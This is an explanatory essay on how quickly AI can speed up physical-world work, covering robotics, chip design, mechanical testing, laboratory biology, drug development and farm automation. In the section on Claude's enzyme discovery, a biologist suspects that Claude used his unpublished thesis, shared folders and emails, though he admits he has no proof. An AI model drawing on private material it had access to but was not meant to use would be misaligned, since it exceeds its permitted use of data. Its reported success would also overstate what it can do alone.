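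Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which started a paid taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. It began offering the public rides without safety drivers in October 2020, eleven years after the project began. By late summer 2026 it operated in 11 cities. Its cars crash less often than human drivers within the areas they serve, but nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car.

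The delay arose because the cars had to handle an enormous number of rare situations, and Waymo had to deal with legal opposition and buy and maintain a fleet. Robots in homes and shops will face similar problems. Roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robots' handling of objects now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If the comparison held exactly, robots would start working for the public without supervision around 2030 and would still be limited to certain places in 2036.

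Robots could progress faster or slower than that. A clumsy robot is less likely to kill someone than a car, so companies can deploy it earlier. But a car in trouble can usually pull over, whereas a robot that freezes may leave a pan on the stove. Human drivers could also collect data for cars while doing a useful job. According to Mindplex's *The challenges in advancing humanoid robots*, Goldberg suggests giving robots the same advantage by using traditional engineering to make them good enough to work, so that they can collect data over time.

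Forecasts from people closer to the industry are close to the taxi timetable. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo helps to sell robots in Europe, so he has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

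### Hands, touch and the case for more data

Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia believe that the approach behind chatbots will produce robots able to do surgery or factory work within a few years. Goldberg disagrees, according to OODA Loop's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further, arguing in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the huge sums investors are spending on their training.

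Much of the dispute is about whether better training can make up for robots' poor hands. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways, and some robot fingertips hold thousands of sensors, but according to Second Thoughts no robot hand combines these with human strength and durability. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, also argues that software alone won't let robots match humans at delicate work.

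Results from 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. π0.7 folds shirts and makes espresso with simple two-fingered grippers, sensing only through cameras and joint positions. Many useful tasks evidently don't need a human hand. But developers tend to choose tasks that their grippers can manage, so success on these tasks is little evidence that the same grippers could tie a thread or feel for a loose screw behind a panel.

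Having a person control a robot remotely can help show whether its hardware or its software is the limit. If a skilled operator can do the job through the robot, its body is good enough and the remaining problem is software. The Optimus bartenders passed this test. If the operator fails too, the cause may be the robot's hands, or a control system that doesn't let the operator feel what the robot touches. In the shirt-folding test, experts failed about a fifth of the time on their first attempts with the unfamiliar arms, though practice would probably eliminate some of those failures. A company that wants to automate a manual job can run this test before paying for any training data.

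## Chips and other hardware

Chip design is a useful test of which of Amodei's two reasons matters more, closeness to AI developers or fast feedback. AI companies depend on chips, and engineers describe chips in code, so the work is close to AI developers and a model can do much of it on a computer. But the final check requires a manufactured chip, which takes months to make. AI should automate chip design almost as fast as programming if closeness matters more, whereas if feedback matters more, it should speed up the steps on the computer but not the wait for the factory.

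### From a specification to a working chip

In March 2026 the start-up Verkor described how its agent designed a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. According to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, the work went through steps that human teams also follow:

1. Verkor's engineers wrote a 219-word specification, with a target speed of 1.6 GHz (1.6 billion clock ticks a second).
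2. The agent planned the processor and wrote it in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The lines of an ordinary program run one after another, but the circuits in a Verilog file all work at the same time.
3. It simulated the circuits running test programs and compared the results with those of a trusted simulator. One mismatch led it to a bug that made the processor carry out instructions it should have skipped after a jump.
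4. Layout software turned the Verilog into logic gates, placed them, connected them with wires and calculated how long signals would take to travel. The agent rewrote the circuits that were too slow, and reached 1.48 GHz.

Verkor stopped at the layout. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured VerCore, and that its layout relied on an academic model of a factory process. A commercial team would next send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which are patterned plates for printing the circuits onto silicon, and then produces the chips. This usually takes about three months, or longer for the most advanced chips. Engineers then test the chips and, if they find a serious fault, correct the design and pay for another run.

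Commercial teams also use formal checks, because simulation can cover only a tiny share of what a chip might have to do. Another Verkor agent tested a circuit for adding and subtracting numbers on 918,000 cases, but two 32-bit inputs can be combined in 2⁶⁴ ways. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A formal check, like the formal proofs used for programs, covers all of them at once.

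A leading-edge chip costs over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months to bring to tape-out, according to Krishna and colleagues. They add that more than half of the spending often goes to verification, or checking the design before manufacture. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are late. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of the masks alone at over $30 million for one of the newest processes. The Krishna figures come from Verkor, which sells a faster way to design chips and so has an interest in making the usual way look slow and expensive.

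### Why teams check so much before manufacture

A programmer who finds a bug after release can send out a corrected version, but nobody can rewire a finished chip. An extra check is therefore worth buying if

cost of the check < reduction in the chance of another run × cost of another run

If another run costs $30 million, a check that cuts the chance of needing one by ten percentage points is worth up to $3 million, before counting the months a rerun would take.

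Despite all this checking, most chips need more than one manufacturing run. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey with Wilson Research Group, 5% of respondents working on chips reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts the figure at 32% for 2020.

The long decline is less certain than it looks. Wilson began recruiting participants differently in 2024, and Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating earlier and later results as equivalent. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but the latest had only 320 participants working on this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. Many of the participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complicated. Siemens also sells verification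 software. Still, even at the historical success rate of about 30% cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, about 70% of projects needed another run.

AI was already common in these teams. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the full survey used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of bugs and to write tests. Only 9.0% called it broadly integrated, and the survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. These figures suggest that faster test-writing has not yet offset the growing complexity of chips. They don't show that AI makes chips worse, and Siemens' Harry Foster warns against blaming any single cause for the decline.

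One reason may be that the hardest faults appear only when all the parts run together. According to Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a product can fail under real conditions even if each part of its chip is correct and software starts up properly on an emulated version. A test-writing agent can't easily test for an interaction that no engineer has thought to specify.

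### What AI does at each stage

AI seems strongest at writing short pieces of hardware code, but its test scores depend heavily on how realistic the tasks are. *ChipBench* (2026) found that MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, solved 95% of the problems in the older benchmark VerilogEval but only 37% of ChipBench's problems, which are closer to industrial work. Newer models have probably passed 37%.

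Models' training also suits hardware less well than software. Verkor's agent sometimes reasoned about Verilog as though it were an ordinary program, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the chip faster. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of software code in the models' training data, and expect the problem to disappear once AI companies take chip design more seriously. This is a reason to expect the automation of chip design to follow that of coding closely, though it applies only to the work done on a computer.

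By May 2026 Verkor had rebuilt its agent around newer models. The agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator for running language models, in about 80 hours from a research paper and a short brief. It produced a layout for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and checked the design in simulation. Verkor could simulate only very short inputs because it had too few servers. The main bottleneck was now human review of the agent's work.

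Verkor predicts that such agents will cut the time to tape-out from 18–36 months to 3–6. Even if it is right, the whole project will speed up less. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and needs two factory runs of three months each, for a total of 30 months. If AI cuts the design time to four months, the project takes ten months. The project is then only three times as fast, although design is six times as fast, because the factory runs still take six months, or 60% of the new total.

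The established suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, also sell agents. All the speed gains reported in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* are claims by the suppliers or their customers, often measured against different baselines. Older, conventional programs still check every change an agent proposes. These checks make the agents safer to use and show how much automated verification the industry had before language models arrived. People still decide what a chip should do and broadly how it should work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

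Few of the published AI designs have reached a factory. GPT-4 wrote all the Verilog for an early one that did, Chip-Chat (2023). *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) reports that the manufactured chip worked as intended, though an experienced designer had guided the model throughout. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven designs that the organisers of a student competition submitted for manufacture. Mentors and professional engineers had finalised nine of them, and the organisers state that they are not claiming a language model designed a correct chip on its own.

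The most ambitious claims about AI-designed chips have the least physical evidence. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) reported that a processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple existing type. The start-up measured this before manufacture, and the figure fell to 3.83 times on 15 workloads that AI had not tuned.

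| Design | What AI did | Furthest reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-Chat | Wrote the Verilog, with an expert's guidance | Manufactured, and it worked |
| Student competition | Helped to write and revise the code | Submitted for manufacture |
| VerCore | Went from specification to layout | Simulation |
| VerTQ | Went from a concept to an FPGA layout | Simulation |
| Frostbite | Designed the architecture, according to the start-up | Tests before manufacture |

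### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used AI to lay out chips for longer, and it manufactured those chips. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a method, later named AlphaChip, that used reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

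A full layout takes too long to serve as the check on every attempt, so the researchers trained the model on a quick estimate:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. A good score on this estimate makes a good chip more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

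Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of Google's method in 2023. The reconstruction usually did worse than a commercial tool and than simulated annealing, a much older technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked for Synopsys, argued that Google's evidence did not support its claims.

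In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied that Kahng's group had departed from the published method by skipping pre-training, in which the model is trained on earlier chips, and by using far less computing power. Google also said it had used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of its AI chips.

The reply weakens the San Diego result, because a method that learns from experience may well do badly without any. But the manufactured chips only show that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to use. To show that they were better than the alternatives, someone would have to lay out the same modern chips with several tools, put equal effort into each, and publish the results. Chip companies rarely release the designs such a test would need.

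### How far to trust the simulator

An agent that learns from simulation can only be as good as the simulator. In November 2026 Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, described agents that improved BOOM, an open processor design that researchers had developed for over a decade. A processor's speed depends on two quantities:

speed = instructions per clock tick × clock ticks per second

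At first, the agents tried to raise only the number of instructions per clock tick. One design executed 74% more per tick, but its slowest circuit took 2.5 times as long, so the clock had to slow down by the same factor. That design would have run about 30% slower than the original (1.74 / 2.5 = 0.70).

Cui and colleagues then gave the agents timing estimates too. The best design, BLOOM, completed 85% more instructions per tick with a 27% faster clock, which made it 2.34 times as fast as the original. The clock estimate came from an open model of an old manufacturing process. When the researchers tried a much more modern commercial process, BLOOM's slowest circuit took about 14% longer than the original's. At that clock speed, BLOOM would be only about 1.6 times as fast (1.85 / 1.14).

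Nobody has manufactured BLOOM. The agents could not practise on the commercial process because its owner keeps the details secret. A company with the right to use those details could give them to its own agents, so the obstacle here is access to data rather than the speed of feedback.

Short tests can also mislead. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) supervised agents that built a processor and ran it on an FPGA board. One change to how the processor predicts its next steps made it faster in a test of 10 repetitions but about 10% slower over 8,000, because it got stuck in a slower state at repetition 238. The slowdown showed up on the board more than three hours before the full simulation finished, and the agents found and fixed the cause.

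Short tests worked better for BLOOM's developers. They trained on excerpts of less than 4 billion instructions. BLOOM was 2.28 times as fast on these excerpts, close to the 2.34 times it reached on the full test of 30 trillion instructions. The developers had carefully chosen the excerpts to represent the full test, after finding that simpler substitutes predicted its results poorly.

With the formula for successive rounds, the times in these studies give a rough comparison:

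| Check | Cycle time | Rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Itoh and Kadomoto's long test on an FPGA | 24.5 minutes | 21,000 |
| The same test in simulation | 3.9 hours | 2,200 |
| One full round of improving BLOOM | 41 hours | 210 |
| A manufactured chip | 3 months or more | 4 at most |

The first two rows leave out the time it takes to write the design. Even so, chip design on a computer allows hundreds or thousands of rounds a year, with slower feedback than most software but far faster feedback than wheat breeding. Testing on an FPGA also avoids the wait for a factory, though it can't reveal faults that depend on how the final chip is made.

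### Mechanical products

Designing a gearbox or a washing machine also begins on a computer. A language model can describe a part as a short program, which computer-aided design (CAD) software turns into a three-dimensional shape. The software can check the part's dimensions and whether it collides with other parts, and a simulator can estimate where it will bend or break. An agent can therefore correct its own designs for simple shapes, much as it corrects code.

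A correct shape is a much smaller part of finished hardware than correct code is of finished software. Every manufactured part differs slightly from its drawing. If five stacked parts are each 0.1 millimetres too thick, the stack is 0.5 millimetres too thick, and a lid that fits in the CAD model may not close. Engineers can allow for this in the model, but only if they know how accurate the factory's machines are.

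A 3D printer can make a plastic prototype overnight, which is good for checking that the part fits. But the prototype may be weaker than a part made in a factory mould, so it is a poor test of strength. Making the mould often takes weeks, and each change to the part's shape can mean altering the mould.

Wear takes the longest to test. A washing machine meant to last ten years at five hours a week has to survive 2,600 hours of washing. Running it day and night takes 108 days, so engineers can fit in about three rounds of testing a year. They can shorten the test with heavier loads or hotter water, but this may cause failures that would never happen in a home, or miss ones that would.

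One machine is also not enough. If n machines all survive, the number needed to show that a share R of all machines would survive, with confidence C, is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To be 95% confident that at least 99% of its machines would last, a company has to test 299 of them without a failure. It can test them all at once, but someone has to build them first, and a significant design change may mean building and testing a new set.

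AI could still save a lot of this work where engineers already have good data. A bearing maker has long records of how its bearings wear, so an agent can calculate which one to use, but no such records exist for a new plastic or an unfamiliar joint. AI will probably speed up the development of products made from proven parts long before it does the same for products that depend on new ones.

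## Laboratory biology and medicine

Biological work starts on a computer, moves to the laboratory bench and, for medicines, ends with tests in people. AI is fast at the first stage where researchers have collected enough good measurements to train it. At the bench, robots can now run thousands of experiments that a language model has designed, though people still prepare the materials. Tests in people take years, so a new drug would take most of a decade to reach patients even if AI designed it in a day.

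### When old measurements can replace new experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within hours.

AlphaFold first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the protein chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network turns these hints into three-dimensional coordinates. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that biologists founded in 1971.

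The stored structures, collected over half a century of slow experiments, also gave developers a fast way to check a model's predictions. A developer could hide a known structure, have the model predict it and measure the error in seconds, with no new experiment. To rule out memorised answers, a contest called CASP tests such programs on unpublished structures. AlphaFold 2's median score there was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

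Few other parts of biology have such a collection. As Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), biologists lack good data more than data in general. The large sets of protein measurements he once collected didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, which part of the cell it was in, or when in the cell's life it was there. Data on people are scarcer still. A model can't easily learn to predict whether a new molecule will damage the liver after a year, because people have taken only a few thousand drugs for that long.

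Even when AI designs proteins well, someone has to make and test them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes binders that Claude designed, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Over 20% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% Anthropic considers typical for the field, though the rate ranged from zero to 90% across the 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

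A better success rate does little to shorten those weeks. If 12% of designs work, a researcher has to test 24 to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and if 25% work, 11 are enough. The laboratory can test either number of designs in parallel, so the better model saves materials but little time. Most of the time saved comes from the design step, which used to take protein engineers months per target.

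### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in stored DNA data. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. This work would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The agents found over 200,000 candidate genes, narrowed these to about 3,500 systems and picked about 20 for a closer look.

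One agent found an odd arrangement of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for one of these enzymes sat beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

People did all the laboratory work that followed. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they put the repeats into *E. coli* and confirmed that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them. But they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, and nobody at Anthropic knew what the system does. Amodei called the finding preliminary when he told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism".

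Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the system was new. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says his team identified and described the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. He also says the sequences are retrons, a known kind of system, and nothing like CRISPR.

Rodríguez Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators, but admits he has no proof that it used any of this for the discovery. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the agents towards them.

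Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. The preprint also describes signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent looked at the sequence, but weaker evidence against the suspicion about Rodríguez Mestre's files, because outsiders can't inspect the model's training data. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, notes that the company had conceded from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

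If Claude found the repeats unaided, doing so in a day is impressive, even though an expert had found them four years earlier. If it had help from unpublished drafts or Anthropic's staff, the 21-hour figure overstates what it can do alone. Either way, finding out what ART does will be the slow part, because it will take many experiments.

### How an automated laboratory works

The most detailed recent account of AI at the bench comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals produces a protein without living cells. Each round went like this:

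1. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for plastic plates with 384 small wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, alongside controls.
2. A checking program rejected any plate that the robots could not make, for example because a mixture called for an ingredient that was not in stock.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the design into instructions. Robot arms and a track moved the plate between instruments, which dispensed the liquids.
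4. The plate stayed at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
5. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. The protein was a fluorescent one, so a brighter well contained more of it.
6. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

Over six months the system completed six rounds, testing 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best published result, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the wells contained nothing but two sugars.

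Besides loading the robots, Ginkgo's staff wrote their procedures. When repeated tests of the same mixture in the first round varied by over 40%, staff changed some of the ingredient solutions, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. By the rule used earlier for wheat plots, that cuts the number of repeats needed more than fivefold. After the third round, staff improved the DNA and the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper reporting the previous record.

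The largest improvement came straight after these changes, so it is hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed to it. Finding out would require a comparison with an ordinary optimisation program given the same robots, ingredients and data. The record also depended on people retesting the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the record mixture produced about a tenth as much protein.

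OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a task unusually well suited to automation, because a glowing protein provides a fast, graded check that works on hundreds of samples at once. The paper acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of their best mixtures on twelve others, they could detect only nine, and six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

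The rounds ran far more slowly than the biology allowed. With a 20-hour reaction, a laboratory could in theory run 438 rounds a year, but this one ran at a rate of 12 a year, or 18 a year in the last two months. The rest of the time presumably went on preparing materials, waiting for instruments and improving the process. Better automation could therefore make this kind of experiment many times faster.

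A 2025 project at the University of Illinois was already faster. Huimin Zhao's group used AI and a robotic laboratory to improve two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks, testing fewer than 500 variants of each. One enzyme became 16 times as active on the desired reaction, and the other 26 times as active at neutral acidity. The group says its system can work on any protein as long as a variant's performance can be measured, so it too depends on a good verifier, and nobody has a one-day test for a protein that affects memory or ageing.

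### Written advice and laboratory skill

Most laboratories have no such robots, so a language model can only tell people what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how much this helps. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to do five tasks on their own, including growing human cells and assembling DNA.

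On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This suggests that some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they look healthy, are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

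However, the results don't fully support the idea that AI can supply the theory but people lack the manual skill. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes a lot of manual skill. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. AI helped less with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those were errors of knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them.

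The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit, since so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

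The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask better questions. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, though trained scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio still carried out the lab work.

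### How long a new drug takes

Steven Paul and colleagues, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated the length and success rate of each stage of drug development in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a small number of people | 1.5 years | 54% |
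| Phase II: first evidence that it helps patients | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

The total is 13.5 years. By Amdahl's law, if AI cut the first stage to zero years, the other nine years would remain and a drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also eliminated the animal tests, the drug would arrive 1.7 times as fast.

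The law applies to the time it takes to develop one drug, but AI could do more to increase the number of drugs that succeed. On these figures, only about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach patients. If better-chosen molecules doubled the Phase II success rate to 68%, about 23% would reach patients, roughly twice as many, without any trial becoming shorter. Phase II is where most drugs turn out not to work in people, and AI's ability to predict these failures better is still largely unproven.

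Which AI-designed drug is the most advanced depends on what counts as AI. Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the clearest examples of an AI-designed drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Insilico says it took 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate. That is three years less than the time in the table, but if every later stage took the usual time, the whole process would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

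In a Phase II trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These two groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so the difference is encouraging but uncertain.

In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. The pill's designers relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind, along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. The results show that a drug designed largely on a computer can succeed in large trials, but it still had to go through the same phases as any other drug.

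### Amodei's case for rapid progress

Amodei accepts most of these obstacles. In his 2024 essay he lists five things that intelligence cannot simply overcome: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

He nevertheless predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The clock starts only when his "country of geniuses" exists, which the essay specifies as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His argument runs as follows:

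1. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as gene editing or better microscopes.
2. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments.
3. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
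4. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

If AI raised the rate from one such discovery a year to ten, a decade would bring 100, as many as a century would at today's rate. Amodei doubts that 100 could be made in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

Amodei also thinks that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. As with the wheat plots, detecting an effect twice as large takes about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after about nine months, and he expects very effective drugs to take around a year from start to finish. But the vaccine trials were also quick because so many people were catching the disease. A drug meant to prevent dementia would need years of follow-up even if it worked perfectly, unless an early sign, such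 as a blood test result, reliably predicted who would become ill.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because the 25 years from discovery to gene-editing tool include an unknown amount of laboratory time that AI could not have skipped. Researchers noticed the repeats in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them to resist viruses. They also needed experiments to find out how the system cuts DNA before they could turn it into a tool in 2012. A cleverer scientist might have chosen these experiments sooner but would still have had to do them.

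The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Science News, for *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?*, that a meaningful change in how people do science "is not really happening yet". He thinks people still have to supply the ideas that go beyond existing knowledge. Claude's search for enzymes fits his view, since Anthropic's scientists chose both the database and the type of enzyme. But Marcus was describing current systems, not the much more capable ones in Amodei's forecast.

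A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raised the opposite objection, that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for years, when it might go far beyond them. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to his essay, where he says he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks each further gain in intelligence will speed up biology less than the one before.

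The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many experiments have to happen one after another. A decade may be plenty for an infection, since a few weeks are often enough to tell whether a drug works. It would be far too short for ageing if researchers had to wait in each trial to see how long people live, which is why Amodei thinks reliable early measures of ageing may be what researchers need most.

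## Farm work

Machines took over most farm work in rich countries long before language models existed, so a forecast for farming has to be about the work that is left. Farming's share of US employment fell from 32.6% in 1910 to 12.2% in 1950 and 1.6% in 2017, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2022).

Between 1948 and 2017, farm labour hours fell by 83% while output grew by nearly 187%, so output per hour of labour rose about 17-fold (2.87 / 0.17). Machines were probably only part of the reason, since chemicals and purchased services may also have replaced labour.

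The fall in hours slowed in the last decade of that period, perhaps because the remaining tasks are harder to mechanise. One driver can harvest a field of wheat with a combine, but strawberry growers still need an average of 110 workers per 100 acres at peak harvest, according to *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026).

### Four tasks compared

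| Task | What the machine has to sense | What it has to handle | First commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a tractor | Its own position | Only the steering | By 2001 |
| Milking | The position of four teats | A cow standing in a stall | 1992 |
| Weeding | Which plants are weeds | Plants it is meant to destroy | Early 2000s |
| Picking soft fruit | Ripe fruit behind leaves and other fruit | Fruit it must not bruise | Mostly still in trials in 2026 |

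Steering is the easiest of the four tasks to automate. An autosteer system uses GPS to keep the tractor on a planned line. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, US farmers used autosteer on 5.3% of corn acreage in 2001 and 58% in 2016. The agency's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* reports that 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used it in 2023. Autosteer hasn't eliminated the driver's job, because the driver often stays in the cab to watch the other equipment.

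Milking requires physical contact with an animal, but the animal stands in a known place. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, describe how a milking robot works:

1. A sensor on the cow's collar opens the stall if she is due for milking. Feed inside encourages her to enter.
2. The robot cleans her teats and finds their position, for example with lasers or ultrasound.
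3. An arm attaches four cups one after another, and sensors check the milk as it flows.
4. The cups come off, the robot disinfects the teats and the stall opens.

The first milking robot on a commercial farm started work in the Netherlands in 1992. *Unlocking insights*, a review of research on these systems, puts the number in use worldwide at about 50,000. Veeteelt's *Dertig jaar melkrobot* (2022) puts it at about 80,000, up from 800 in 2000.

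Adoption of milking robots varies greatly between countries. About one in three Dutch dairy farms used them in 2023 (Mons, 2024, *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*). In Denmark, SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026) lists robots in 40% of the herds in the country's milk recording scheme, and those herds have 34% of the cows. In the US, only 3% of dairy farms had robots in 2021, and these farms produced 6% of the country's milk.

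USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* explains the low US adoption of milking robots by farm size. The smallest farms rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them little cash. The largest would have to rebuild their milking parlours, and their labour costs per litre are already low. Adoption was therefore highest, at 13%, on farms with 150 to 499 cows. Suppliers sell a robotic carousel for very large herds that typically needs one operator instead of four to six. McFadden and Raff found that probably fewer than ten US farms had one in 2024.

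A weeding machine has to tell weeds from crops, but it doesn't have to keep the weeds intact. Herbicides and tractor-drawn hoes had replaced most hand weeding in the main field crops before camera-guided hoes came on the market in the early 2000s. In 2022 John Deere introduced a sprayer that can detect weeds among corn, soybeans or cotton and spray only the weeds.

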